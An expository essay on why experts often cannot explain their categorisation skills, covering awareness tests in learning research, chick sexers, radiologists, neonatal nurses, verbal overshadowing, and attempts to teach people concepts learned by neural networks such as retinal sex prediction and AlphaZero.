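Under the information criterion, a test of whether learners can state what they learned must ask about the information they actually used. Suppose an experimenter asks a learner to state the diagonal boundary between A lines and B lines, and she can't. If she has been calling the shorter lines A and getting 75% right, her failure doesn't show that her knowledge is unconscious, because she never learned the diagonal and the experimenter didn't ask about the rule she did learn.

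The sensitivity criterion requires that the question bring out conscious knowledge at least as well as the performance test does. A learner sorting lines on a screen can see each line as she sorts it. If the experimenter later asks her in another room what she went by, she may have forgotten or may leave out something she isn't sure of. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as similar as possible, changing only the instructions.

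Shanks and St. John applied these requirements to a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and others. People pressed a button to show in which quarter of the screen a target had appeared. The positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials of each series together determined the position on the seventh. Across 4,608 series, people became faster on the seventh trial, but nobody could state any of the rules. However, people didn't need the complete rules to become faster, because the sixth position alone made two of the four quarters twice as likely as the others. Someone who had noticed this and said so would still have counted as unaware. Shanks and St. John also doubted that verbal answers given away from the task could reveal everything people knew.

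David Shanks and Mark St. John concluded in 1994 that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in any of the areas they reviewed. They suspected that people who can't report a rule have often memorised examples or fragments instead. Someone who had done so might truthfully say "it looks like one I saw before" and not be using a hidden rule at all.

Questioning people while they learn can make them aware of something they would otherwise have missed. In a conditioning experiment by Baeyens and others, people seemed to be aware of 18% of the relationships between stimuli when the experimenters tested their awareness only after learning, and 77% when the experimenters also questioned them during learning.

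A better question can also allow imperfect answers. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a questionnaire that asked people to state the rule they had used to sort shapes or, if they hadn't found a perfect one, the best rule they had come up with. Accepting imperfect rules helps with the information criterion. The questionnaire does less for sensitivity, because people answered it only after finishing all the tasks.

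Shanks and St. John were concerned with awareness rather than verbal description. A learner who can't describe an A line but can consciously pick out what matters when she sees one would count as aware, even though she could give other people no description to use. Evidence that learners are aware of a cue therefore doesn't prove that the cue is easy to name.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of COVIS reply to the difficulty objection with evidence from animals. Ashby and Valentin describe an experiment in which pigeons learned a one-part rule and a diagonal equally fast. They argue that if the diagonal were inherently harder, pigeons should struggle with it even more than people do. Ashby adds that rats also learn the two equally fast. Monkeys, like people, learn the rule faster.

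This is good evidence that the diagonal isn't harder for every learner. But monkeys can't state rules in words, so their advantage can't come from language. Ashby and Valentin suggest it may come from selective attention, the ability to concentrate on one dimension and ignore the other. An animal that can't do this would gain nothing from a category that depends on length alone. Single-system theories also rely on selective attention, so the pigeon results don't show whether learners have one system or several.

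The memory experiments are harder for critics to explain. A distracting task does more harm to rule-based learning than to diagonal learning. If difficulty were all that mattered, the opposite should happen, because people generally learn the rule-based task faster. Dunn and colleagues answer that this result, too, can depend on procedural details that should not matter under COVIS, citing 2007 experiments by Stanton and Nosofsky.

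In 2025, Edmunds and colleagues concluded that neither COVIS nor single-system accounts easily explained their results. Ashby argued much more confidently in 2026 that no single-system account explains the many differences between the two kinds of learning. He does give up the original theory's assumption that people often switch between systems from one trial to the next. In his simulations, the only models that matched people's behaviour switched when rules were doing badly and the procedural system was already doing reasonably well, and included a penalty for switching.

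However, Ashby judges which system people use by fitting straight boundaries, the method that Donkin and colleagues criticised. If some people he classes as procedural are actually using two-part rules, the use of rules that people can state may be even more common than he now believes.

Single-system models also have gaps. The model described in *REFRESH* bases its decisions on similarity, and its developers don't expect it to account for every effect. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* proposes a compromise between single-system and multiple-system accounts, in which one neural network learns both by using examples it has just seen and by gradually changing its connections over many examples. These two kinds of learning have different properties and compete, so they can produce the differences that COVIS attributes to separate systems.

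The delays and memory tasks in the COVIS experiments show how people learn, but not whether a particular learner could describe her category afterwards. Edmunds and colleagues, for example, do not report asking anyone to try. For the question of what people can say, this limitation matters more than how many learning systems there are.

Long practice weakens the link further. Ashby and Valentin describe people who sorted pictures for almost 14,000 trials over 23 sessions. By the end, people whose categories followed a simple rule were no faster or more accurate than those whose categories were separated by a diagonal boundary. Swapping the response buttons then disrupted both groups equally, and an extra memory task disrupted neither. Many professional chick sexers and radiologists have had more practice than that. Even if laboratory tests showed that these experts sort automatically, the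 experts might still have begun with a rule they could state.

### Would the sexers and radiologists pass?

None of the main studies of chick sexers or radiologists meets both of Shanks and St. John's requirements. The remark by R. D. Martin's colleague that there was "nothing there" doesn't meet them either, because nobody tested what he knew.

Biederman and Shiffrar's interviews don't meet these criteria either, because the sexers answered from memory, without chicks in front of them. Conditions were much closer to those of sorting when Heimer Carlson circled the important part of each photograph, and he could show where to look. The sexers showed more knowledge on this stricter test. If they also recognise rare types by comparing them with chicks they remember, asking for a rule would miss that knowledge.

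The experiments in which radiologists clicked on the abnormality probably fail both requirements. The researchers asked where the cancer was, which may not be the information the radiologists used, and clicking from memory is an insensitive test of what they had seen. Counting nearby clicks as correct, as Carrigan, Wardle and Rich also did, helps only with sensitivity. Studies that collected only abnormality ratings can't show what the radiologists were aware of.

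DiGirolamo and colleagues also fall short of the information criterion, because they asked their students only whether they had known or guessed.

Researchers could already run a fair test on chick sexers, because Biederman and Shiffrar identified a likely cue. They could show sexers a new set of photographs twice, asking first for the chick's sex and then whether the bead is convex. If the answers about the bead predicted sex as well as the sexers' own judgements did, the sexers could report the information they needed. If their judgements of sex were reliably more accurate, they would be using information that their answers about the bead did not capture. The researchers could then ask about other features, or about remembered types, before concluding that any of the knowledge was unconscious.

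This test isn't possible with mammograms yet, because nobody knows which texture to ask about. Researchers could show radiologists pairs of altered images and ask which differences they notice, then check whether those differences also change the radiologists' half-second ratings. Until someone identifies the cue, a radiologist's failure to name it is weak evidence that she is unaware of it.

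## Asking experts to explain, and what explaining does to the skill

Experts who cannot say how they do something may still be able to answer questions about particular cases. In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care, who look after premature and very ill newborns. Some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the nurses could not at first describe how they did this, but that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, by asking about particular babies, could identify many of the signs the nurses were responding to, including some that no medical or nursing publication had yet described.

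A few signs were even the opposite of those in adults. Gary Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) gives the example of irritability, which tends to increase in adults with an infection but decreases in premature babies. If a tiny baby has cried every time a nurse lifted it onto the scales and one day doesn't cry, the nurse should worry. Cues like this are also evidence that the nurses weren't just repeating what they had learned in training.

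Klein helped to invent the interview method, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, co-wrote the account with him. They also report that Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a course for new nurses.

### Asking about one baby at a time

The critical decision method is a retrospective interview about unusual real events, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. Klein and two colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying commanders of firefighting crews. They had expected commanders to choose between two options, but the interviews suggested that a commander usually thought of only one, imagined how it would turn out, and changed it if he foresaw a problem.

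In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the method to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five nurses with one to three years in intensive care. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours.

The interviewer first asked the nurse to describe an incident in which she had suspected the disease and been right. Together they drew a timeline and marked each point at which the nurse's assessment of the baby had changed. The interviewer then asked what she had noticed, thought and suspected at each stage. Afterwards the nurse described one case in which she had wrongly suspected the disease and another in which she had missed the early signs.

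The incidents contained 117 stages, nearly four per incident. Militello sorted the stages by how worried the nurse had been, from level 1 to level 4, and counted how often each cue came up.

| Cue | Level 1 (28 stages) | Level 2 (20 stages) | Level 3 (43 stages) | Level 4 (26 stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly measures larger | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
| Fluid drawn back from the stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
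| More pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart | not among the most frequent | 35% | 58% | 42% |

The nursing textbooks of the time listed the signs of the disease without saying which came early and which late. Militello could use the interviews to write something closer to a procedure. One or two early signs in the gut make an experienced nurse suspicious, and she starts looking for signs of infection. If she finds any, she usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, means the baby needs immediate attention. Any one early sign may be harmless, so the nurse also checks the baby's chart for another explanation.

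To answer a general question about her skill, the nurse has to give a theory of it, which she may never have needed before. If the researcher asks about one baby instead, she only has to recall what she saw that night and when she began to worry. She doesn't have to know which observation mattered, because the researcher can compare many incidents to see what came just before each change of mind. Biederman and Shiffrar found the chick sexers' cue in much the same way, by comparing the parts of the photographs that Heimer Carlson had circled.

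In these interviews, the nurse already knows how the case turned out, and may remember the signs that fit the outcome better than the ones that don't. Asking about false alarms and missed cases could help correct for this, but Militello's table combines all the incidents, so it shows what worried the nurses, not how well each sign predicted the disease. Two people who separately coded a sample of the stages agreed well about the cues, but that shows only that they understood the nurses in the same way.

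Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the expert nurses and the less experienced ones. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies. Or the interviews may have recovered what all competent nurses know and missed what makes the best ones better. With only five nurses in the less experienced group, it's hard to tell. One of the cues on her list of signs of infection is "look of the baby", which suggests that the nurses still hadn't put some of their skill into words after two hours of questioning.

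In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (2016), Patterson, Militello and colleagues later also applied the method to the early recognition of sepsis, because trainee doctors were working shorter hours and had fewer chances to manage critically ill patients.

### Aircraft, distant birds and expert systems

In 1940, under threat of invasion, Britain needed many people who could identify aircraft quickly but had only a few enthusiasts who were already good at it. Horsey, citing a 1958 article by Allan, reports that these spotters could not tell the training centres how to teach their skill.

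This failure differs slightly from being unable to name a cue. A spotter might know that one aircraft has squarer wingtips than another, but not know why he can now see this in half a second or how to teach a recruit to do the same. The difficulty did not last. Horsey reports that modern training tells soldiers which features to attend to, and that this makes them faster and more accurate.

Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for what they recognise when a bird is too far away, or visible too briefly, for them to make out its features. Horsey says that experienced bird-watchers take in the jizz as a whole and cannot say which features make it up. They trust it, but generally want to confirm the identification by more objective means.

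He explains why with a story about some bird-watchers who spotted a distant wader with a jizz that none of them recognised. Word spread and a crowd gathered, but the bird stayed too far off for anyone to identify it. When it landed near the hide, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

Horsey tells this story as a warning, but it is also an accidental experiment. Removing the tail changed the bird's jizz, so the tail must normally contribute to it, whether or not any of the bird-watchers would have mentioned tails. The story doesn't show whether they register the tail as a separate feature, as Horsey's theory holds, or only notice that the bird's proportions are wrong.

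Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to build expert systems, programs that store an expert's knowledge as rules such as "if the patient has X and Y, suspect Z". Getting the rules out of the expert took much longer than writing the software. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called knowledge acquisition its critical bottleneck.

Experts found it hard to explain their skill partly because of the form their answers had to take. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a US Army report on the critical decision method, criticises the usual techniques as attempts to force what experts said into the formats that expert systems already used. An expert who recognises a situation by its resemblance to earlier ones has no natural way to express that as a list of if-then rules.

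Experts explained their reasoning better when they had a specific mistake to correct. In the 1970s Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to help doctors add rules to MYCIN, an expert system for bacterial infections. When MYCIN got a case wrong, TEIRESIAS showed the doctor the reasoning behind the error and prompted them for what was missing. The doctor had to explain only one case, as the nurse did with her timeline.

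Even when an expert supplies rules, they may not be very good. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases, one from a plant pathologist and one that a program had derived from examples of diseased plants. On new cases, the pathologist's rules gave the right diagnosis as their first choice 71.8% of the time, and the program's rules did so 97.6% of the time. The experiment didn't measure the pathologist's own accuracy. If he was more accurate than his rules, which seems likely, they left out some of what he knew.

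### Reasons that sound right

The pathologist's rules were incomplete, but an explanation can also be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people often explain their own judgements by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by looking inward.

In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% the next, 31% the next and 40% the pair on the far right. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference when asked directly.

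The shoppers' explanations left out something that had affected their choices. But Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that researchers in such experiments ask people about something they could hardly have observed. The effect of position appears only when you add up the choices of many shoppers. Each shopper saw one row of stockings once, and could not know what she would have picked from a different arrangement.

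Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more specific objection in 2014. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, compares each pair of stockings with the best so far, and tends to prefer the one she has just examined. She will usually choose a pair on the right. If she then says she chose it because it seemed better made, she may be describing her reason accurately. Position affected which pair seemed better, but she did not consider position when choosing.

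This criticism of the stockings experiment seems fair, and the experiment is weaker evidence that people misjudge their own reasons than its fame suggests. The criticism also matters for experts. A radiologist who says that a breast "looked busy" may be right about her impression and still not know what in the image produced it.

Nisbett and Wilson's broader point still holds, because it also applies to correct explanations. A chick sexer who says he goes by the roundness of the bead may be reporting what guides him or repeating what his trainer told him, and he would use the same words either way. Telling which requires checking whether his judgements follow the bead's roundness, as the judgements of five professionals did when they called a female with a convex-looking bead male.

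Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. They defend the interviews with nurses only as a basis for inferring how people make judgments.

### When describing makes recognition worse

Asking for an explanation may also interfere with the skill. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did something unrelated. Those who described it were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. The two researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

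The researchers thought the description interfered with the visual memory without destroying it. In a later experiment, people had to choose from the line-up quickly, which gave them little time to consult their description, and the harm went away.

In 2014 a group of laboratories published their plans in advance and then repeated the robbery experiment in two versions. In 31 laboratories people described the robber straight after the video, then did another task for 20 minutes before they saw the line-up. Describing him made them only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him. In 22 laboratories people did the 20-minute task first and described the robber just before the line-up, which made them 16 points less likely to identify him.

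The effect is real, but it is smaller than Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first found and depends heavily on timing. In the second version, people described an older memory and also had less time to recover from describing it, so we can't tell from the replication how much each difference mattered. Either way, giving the police a description at the scene probably does very little harm to a witness's ability to recognize the culprit later.

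Mickes and Wixted objected in 2015 that people who had struggled to describe the robber may have lost confidence and said more often that he wasn't in the line-up. Because he was in every line-up, this would lower the number of correct choices even if they could tell faces apart as well as before. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in criterion, not in d'. Answering the objection requires line-ups without the robber, so that researchers can count false identifications too.

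A related experiment measured people's judgements instead of their memory. Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at a consumer magazine had already ranked. Among students who simply rated the jams, the average correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55. Among those who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each jam, it was 0.11. The students who gave reasons probably gave more weight to whatever was easiest to put into words. But they were not jam experts, and a preference that differs from the experts' is not necessarily a mistake.

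### Tasting skill without the vocabulary

In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler tested whether describing a wine always makes it harder to recognize. They compared people who hardly drank wine, regular wine drinkers with no training, and trained experts. Each person tasted a red wine, either described it or did an unrelated verbal task, and then tried to pick the same wine out of four.

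Describing the wine impaired only the untrained regular drinkers' performance. Melcher and Schooler attributed this to a gap between what people could taste and what they could put into words. The regular drinkers had learned to taste differences they had no words for, so their descriptions left out most of what they knew. The experts had words for what they could taste. The people who hardly drank wine had few words, but also little tasting skill for those words to interfere with.

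Experts and regular drinkers differ in many other ways, such as how much they care about wine, so the comparison doesn't prove that vocabulary made the difference. Melcher and Schooler (2004) therefore created the mismatch with mushrooms. They gave some people practice at telling mushrooms apart by eye and taught others facts and terms about them. Describing a mushroom then made recognition worse only for those who had practised by eye. This result is close to what the wine theory predicts and is better evidence because the experimenters decided who learned what.

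On this account, people who have learned a category from feedback alone would be the most vulnerable, since they acquire the skill without learning words for it. The same may be true of faces, since hardly anyone can describe faces as well as they can recognise them.

These recognition experiments all test memory for a single face, wine or mushroom that is no longer there. A chick sexer has the chick in her hand and isn't trying to remember it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that explaining would make an expert worse at sorting. Researchers can still interview her, but they have reason to collect her judgements before her explanations.

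### The question, the words or the skill

When an expert can't explain what she does, the easiest thing to change is the question, and the nurses show how much difference that can make. Asking only "How do you know?" reveals very little about what she can report. The chick sexer who said there was "nothing there" might have said more if someone had handed him the chick and asked how it differed from the previous one.

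A lack of vocabulary is a more likely explanation when someone can point to a cue, or pick out another example of it, but cannot describe it. You can test this by supplying the words. If a regular wine drinker learns what "tannic" means and can then describe a wine well enough for a friend to find it among four, she was missing a word. This test works only if someone already has a word for the cue. Radiologists have terms for lumps and specks of calcium, but none for whatever makes a lesion-free breast look abnormal at a glance, so they may lack the words they need, as untrained wine drinkers do.

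That leaves skills that experts cannot explain, whatever they are asked and whatever vocabulary they are given. It is very difficult to show that a skill belongs in this group because, as Shanks and St. John argued, the researcher must have asked about the information the expert was really using. Of the cases so far, the radiologists' first impression is the best candidate. The neonatal nurses' skill once seemed just as mysterious, but it mostly does not belong here, because their judgements rested on events that unfolded over hours and the chart already had names for them, such as "girth" and "apnoea". A half-second impression of texture gives an interviewer much less to ask about.

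Researchers can also describe an expert's judgement without asking her anything. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein recount, Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from a personality test whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He used each clinician's decisions to estimate how heavily that clinician weighted each of the test's 11 scales, then used the resulting formula to classify new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was modelled on, mainly because it applied the same weights every time.

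Goldberg could do this because the test had already given each patient 11 named scores. Researchers used a similar approach to predict radiologists' half-second ratings from 130 measurements of texture, and it worked fairly well. But a formula built on a measurement like "cluster shade" is no easier to teach to a trainee than the impression it predicts.

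## Categories that networks learned first and people tried to understand

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They had no reason to think that these photographs reveal a patient's sex until Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* that a neural network could predict it with an AUC of 0.97, close to the perfect score of 1.

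A chick-sexing trainer knows roughly what students should look at. The Google researchers who built this network did not know what separates the two kinds of retina, and could find out only by studying the network or the photographs.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin and colleagues were looking for signs of heart disease risk in retinal photographs, and sex was one of several things they tried to predict. They trained a neural network on photographs from 284,335 patients, adjusting its 22 million weights slightly after each error, which is close to training by feedback alone.

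The researchers tested the network on 12,026 British patients, about 90% of them white, and 999 patients at American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease, more than half of them Hispanic. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. The American clinics also used several kinds of camera, so the network probably did not depend on a quirk of one population or one machine. However, the training photographs came from the same two sources, so the network was not tested on images from a new source.

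The 2017 paper reports no specific check for indirect cues to sex. Smoking could not explain such accurate predictions of sex, even if more of the men smoked, because about one patient in ten smoked and the network predicted smoking with an AUC of only 0.71.

The researchers then made heat maps of the areas that mattered most for each prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for predictions of sex, without knowing what each map was meant to explain. They agreed that 78 highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71 highlighted the blood vessels. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately for this purpose, so the main network may have used other areas. Even an accurate map would show only where to look, like the circles Heimer Carlson drew on the chick photographs.

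*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other teams soon did, though with somewhat lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that clinicians built without writing any code. Its AUC was 0.93 on photographs from the same British source as its training data. On 252 photographs from a different eye hospital, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. There it classified 85.4% of healthy eyes correctly, but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This suggests that the network used the fovea, although disease may have changed other parts of those eyes too.

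*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes another network, by Munk and others, with an AUC of 0.80. Ilanchezian and others (2021) used a network designed to make its evidence easier to trace. They found that most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula, the area around the fovea, but they could not say which features in these areas differed.

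### Fourteen guesses about the retina

In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to identify the features a network uses to tell male from female eyes, as well as where those features are. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, leaving out any eye with signs of disease so that the network could not rely on illnesses that are more common in one sex. They then used a program to alter photographs so that the network would classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. In the "female" versions, the disc faded.

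The researchers used these images as a source of ideas, not as an explanation. They wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men have more vessel branches and a larger optic disc, and measured each feature in 100 new photographs. Nine guesses held up, and five of those held up again in another 400 photographs.

The table gives the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations, the same unit as d'.

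| Feature found in men | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences shrank in the second test, which is common when researchers first pick out the largest effects in a small sample, so the second test gives better estimates. Even these may be less certain than they look, because the 500 photographs came from only 367 patients and the statistical tests counted each eye separately. One person's two eyes are probably more alike than the eyes of two people.

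Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Everyone first saw 100 pairs of photographs and picked the one from a man in each pair, without feedback. They then had about 15 minutes of training, in which they read descriptions of the features, saw illustrations and practised on 50 pairs for which they were given the right answers. Finally, they took another 100-pair test without feedback.

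The ophthalmologists went from 52% to 66% correct, and so did the others. Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage, before or after the lesson, even though they usually knew whether a patient was a man or a woman and so had already seen thousands of labelled examples. They probably learned nothing from these examples because they had no reason to look for a difference. Horsey's view that people pick up cues only from what they attend to would predict this.

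Accuracy at picking the man's photograph from a pair measures the same thing as AUC, so we can compare people's scores directly with the networks'.

| Who or what judged the photographs | AUC or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, on two test sets | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| People after the lesson | 0.66 |
| People before the lesson | 0.52 |

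After the lesson, people scored 0.16 above chance, about a third of the 0.47 margin achieved by Poplin and colleagues' network. Their scores were much closer to that of the small network that had inspired the lesson. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from that network, but even equal scores would not prove this.

The differences are small, which suggests why people did not do better. If the five features were independent, combining them optimally would give a d' of about 0.55, or an AUC of 0.65. The five probably contain less information than that, because the first two features and the total length measure much the same vessels. The Google network's AUC of 0.97 requires a d' of about 2.7, so most of what it uses has no name yet. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*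 (2024), Ipek Oruc, who led the study, draws the same conclusion from people's scores.

It is also unclear how much the descriptions helped, because everyone practised with feedback too. Ophthalmologists scored 74% during the practice and the others scored 80%, both higher than on the test afterwards. Perhaps they quickly lost some of what they had learned, or the practice pairs were easier. A group that only practised and a group that only read the descriptions would have helped to separate the two effects.

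Another team, led by Yamashita, measured about 40 features that eye doctors already had names for, instead of using a network. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a formula combining such features reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues call the same figure an accuracy. Women's retinas were greener and bluer than men's, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

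Delavari and colleagues object that testing so many features on one set of images without correcting for the number of tests will produce some false positives. But the two teams' findings agree on one point, since a brighter retina in women is consistent with a darker ring around the disc in men. Neither team showed that a network uses this difference. Testing that would require brightening the ring in a photograph of a man's retina, changing nothing else, and checking whether the network becomes less likely to classify it as male.

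### Race from X-rays

Networks can also recognise a social category in medical images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists could not do. The version published in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author, reported AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

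None of the obvious explanations tested could account for the result alone. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. However, testing these cues one at a time does not rule out a combination of many weak ones.

The team also filtered the images, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, but networks could still predict race after the filter removed either fine or coarse detail. They could also predict it from images of different parts of the body. The researchers therefore could not isolate a feature for radiologists to look for.

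Some of the signal may come from how hospitals take and process the images. In 2024 William Lotter found that technical settings influenced networks' predictions of race in two widely used collections of chest X-rays. If hospitals with different patients use different settings, a network can learn something about race from them, and describing that cue would tell us about the hospitals rather than the patients' bodies.

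This matters because a network trained to diagnose disease could use race without anyone noticing, since doctors can't see the cue themselves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers studied it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a known property, such as whether a king is in danger, from a network's internal activity. The researchers found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, although its training included no human games. However, they could only use probes to test for concepts that somebody had already thought of.

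Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players did not yet have. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in this internal activity, which in practice means a set of weights, one for each number. To measure how strongly a concept is present in a position, you multiply each number by its weight and add up the results:

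score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where the z's are the network's numbers for the position and the w's are the weights. Suppose one position gives the numbers 3, 1 and 5, and another gives 3, 4 and 2. If the concept is present only in the first, the weights 0, 0 and 1 will do, because they give scores of 5 and 2. Many other weights would also put the two positions in the right order. The method prefers sets in which most weights are zero.

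The researchers used AlphaZero's own choices to find the weights for a concept, so they didn't need to name the concept first. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before each move. The researchers compared positions along the continuation it rated best with positions along inferior ones, and searched for weights that gave the positions from the best continuation higher scores. Weights found this way may represent a goal that takes AlphaZero several moves to reach.

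Most such directions are useless to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that passed two tests. To test teachability, they trained another network on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. To test novelty, they checked whether the concept contained information absent from human games. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000.

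Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They first solved positions chosen to illustrate each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions illustrating the same concepts. They saw only examples, with no description of what the examples had in common. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

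This result is impressive because the players had little left to learn from other people. But the study was very small, and Schut and colleagues call it preliminary. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters, although the researchers included a comparison when they taught the student network. The players may have improved because the later positions were easier, or because they learned something general, such as to take AlphaZero's stranger-looking moves seriously, rather than any particular concept. In a fairer test, the same four players could each study half the concepts and then solve new positions for all of them. If they improved only on the concepts they had studied, neither explanation would account for it.

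Even then, we would not know whether a grandmaster could explain a concept to someone else, because the study measured only the moves the players chose. The teachability test doesn't settle this either, because it shows that a concept can pass between networks, which doesn't require words.

### Image features people cannot see

The grandmasters could see everything on the board, but a network can use differences in an image that are too small for people to notice. Researchers first noticed this sensitivity through adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look the same to us but cause a network to misclassify them.

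In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples fool networks because networks rely on real patterns in the data. They called these patterns non-robust features because they are highly predictive but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Many other researchers treated adversarial examples as a malfunction.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on a large collection of deliberately mislabeled photographs. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a randomly chosen category, then gave it that label. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", so the labels would look like nonsense to a person. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained information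 that networks can use to recognize real cats, because nothing else in the training photographs connected the images with their labels.

Later work limits this conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests patterns that are useful for sorting labelled images and finds them much less useful when a network learns without labels, which suggests that they are partly a product of how researchers train classifiers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no such patterns and only exploit blind spots in one particular network. So a network's reaction to a change we can't see doesn't by itself show that it has found a real category.

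These features differ from the ones in the retina. If someone alters a dog photograph in a way a viewer can't see, feedback could not teach her to sort images by that difference unless practice first made her able to see it. A computer could exaggerate the alteration until it became visible, but she still couldn't use it in ordinary photographs.

The retinal features can be visible but still hard to use. Men in Delavari and colleagues' second test averaged about 351 vessel branches and women about 335. Anyone can see a branch when it is pointed out, but nobody can judge a 5% difference in number by eye, especially when people of the same sex differ by much more than that. To use this cue, a person may need a computer's branch count more than a better description.

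We also can't conclude that people are unable to see whatever else the Google network uses, because Delavari and colleagues gave them only 50 practice trials, far fewer than Hegdé's trainees needed with mammograms. If people practised on thousands of retinal images and improved on new ones, that would show they can see at least some of the remaining cue. If they stayed at 66%, the cue might be invisible to them, or they might need a different kind of training.

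### New words for machine concepts

If people can learn a category from examples but have no word for it, they can invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose doing this for the concepts AI systems use. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

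Researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

These experiments show that people can give a model a new word for something they already understand and can describe in ordinary English, such as "long" or "varied". Neither experiment tests the harder task of finding a word for something the model distinguishes and people do not.

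Later in 2025, Hewitt and others asked models to describe what their new words meant. They tested each description by giving it to a model in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. This is a good test because a description can sound right and still fail it. But some descriptions that made little sense to people also passed, because they contained words that affected the model much as the new word did but seemed unrelated to it.

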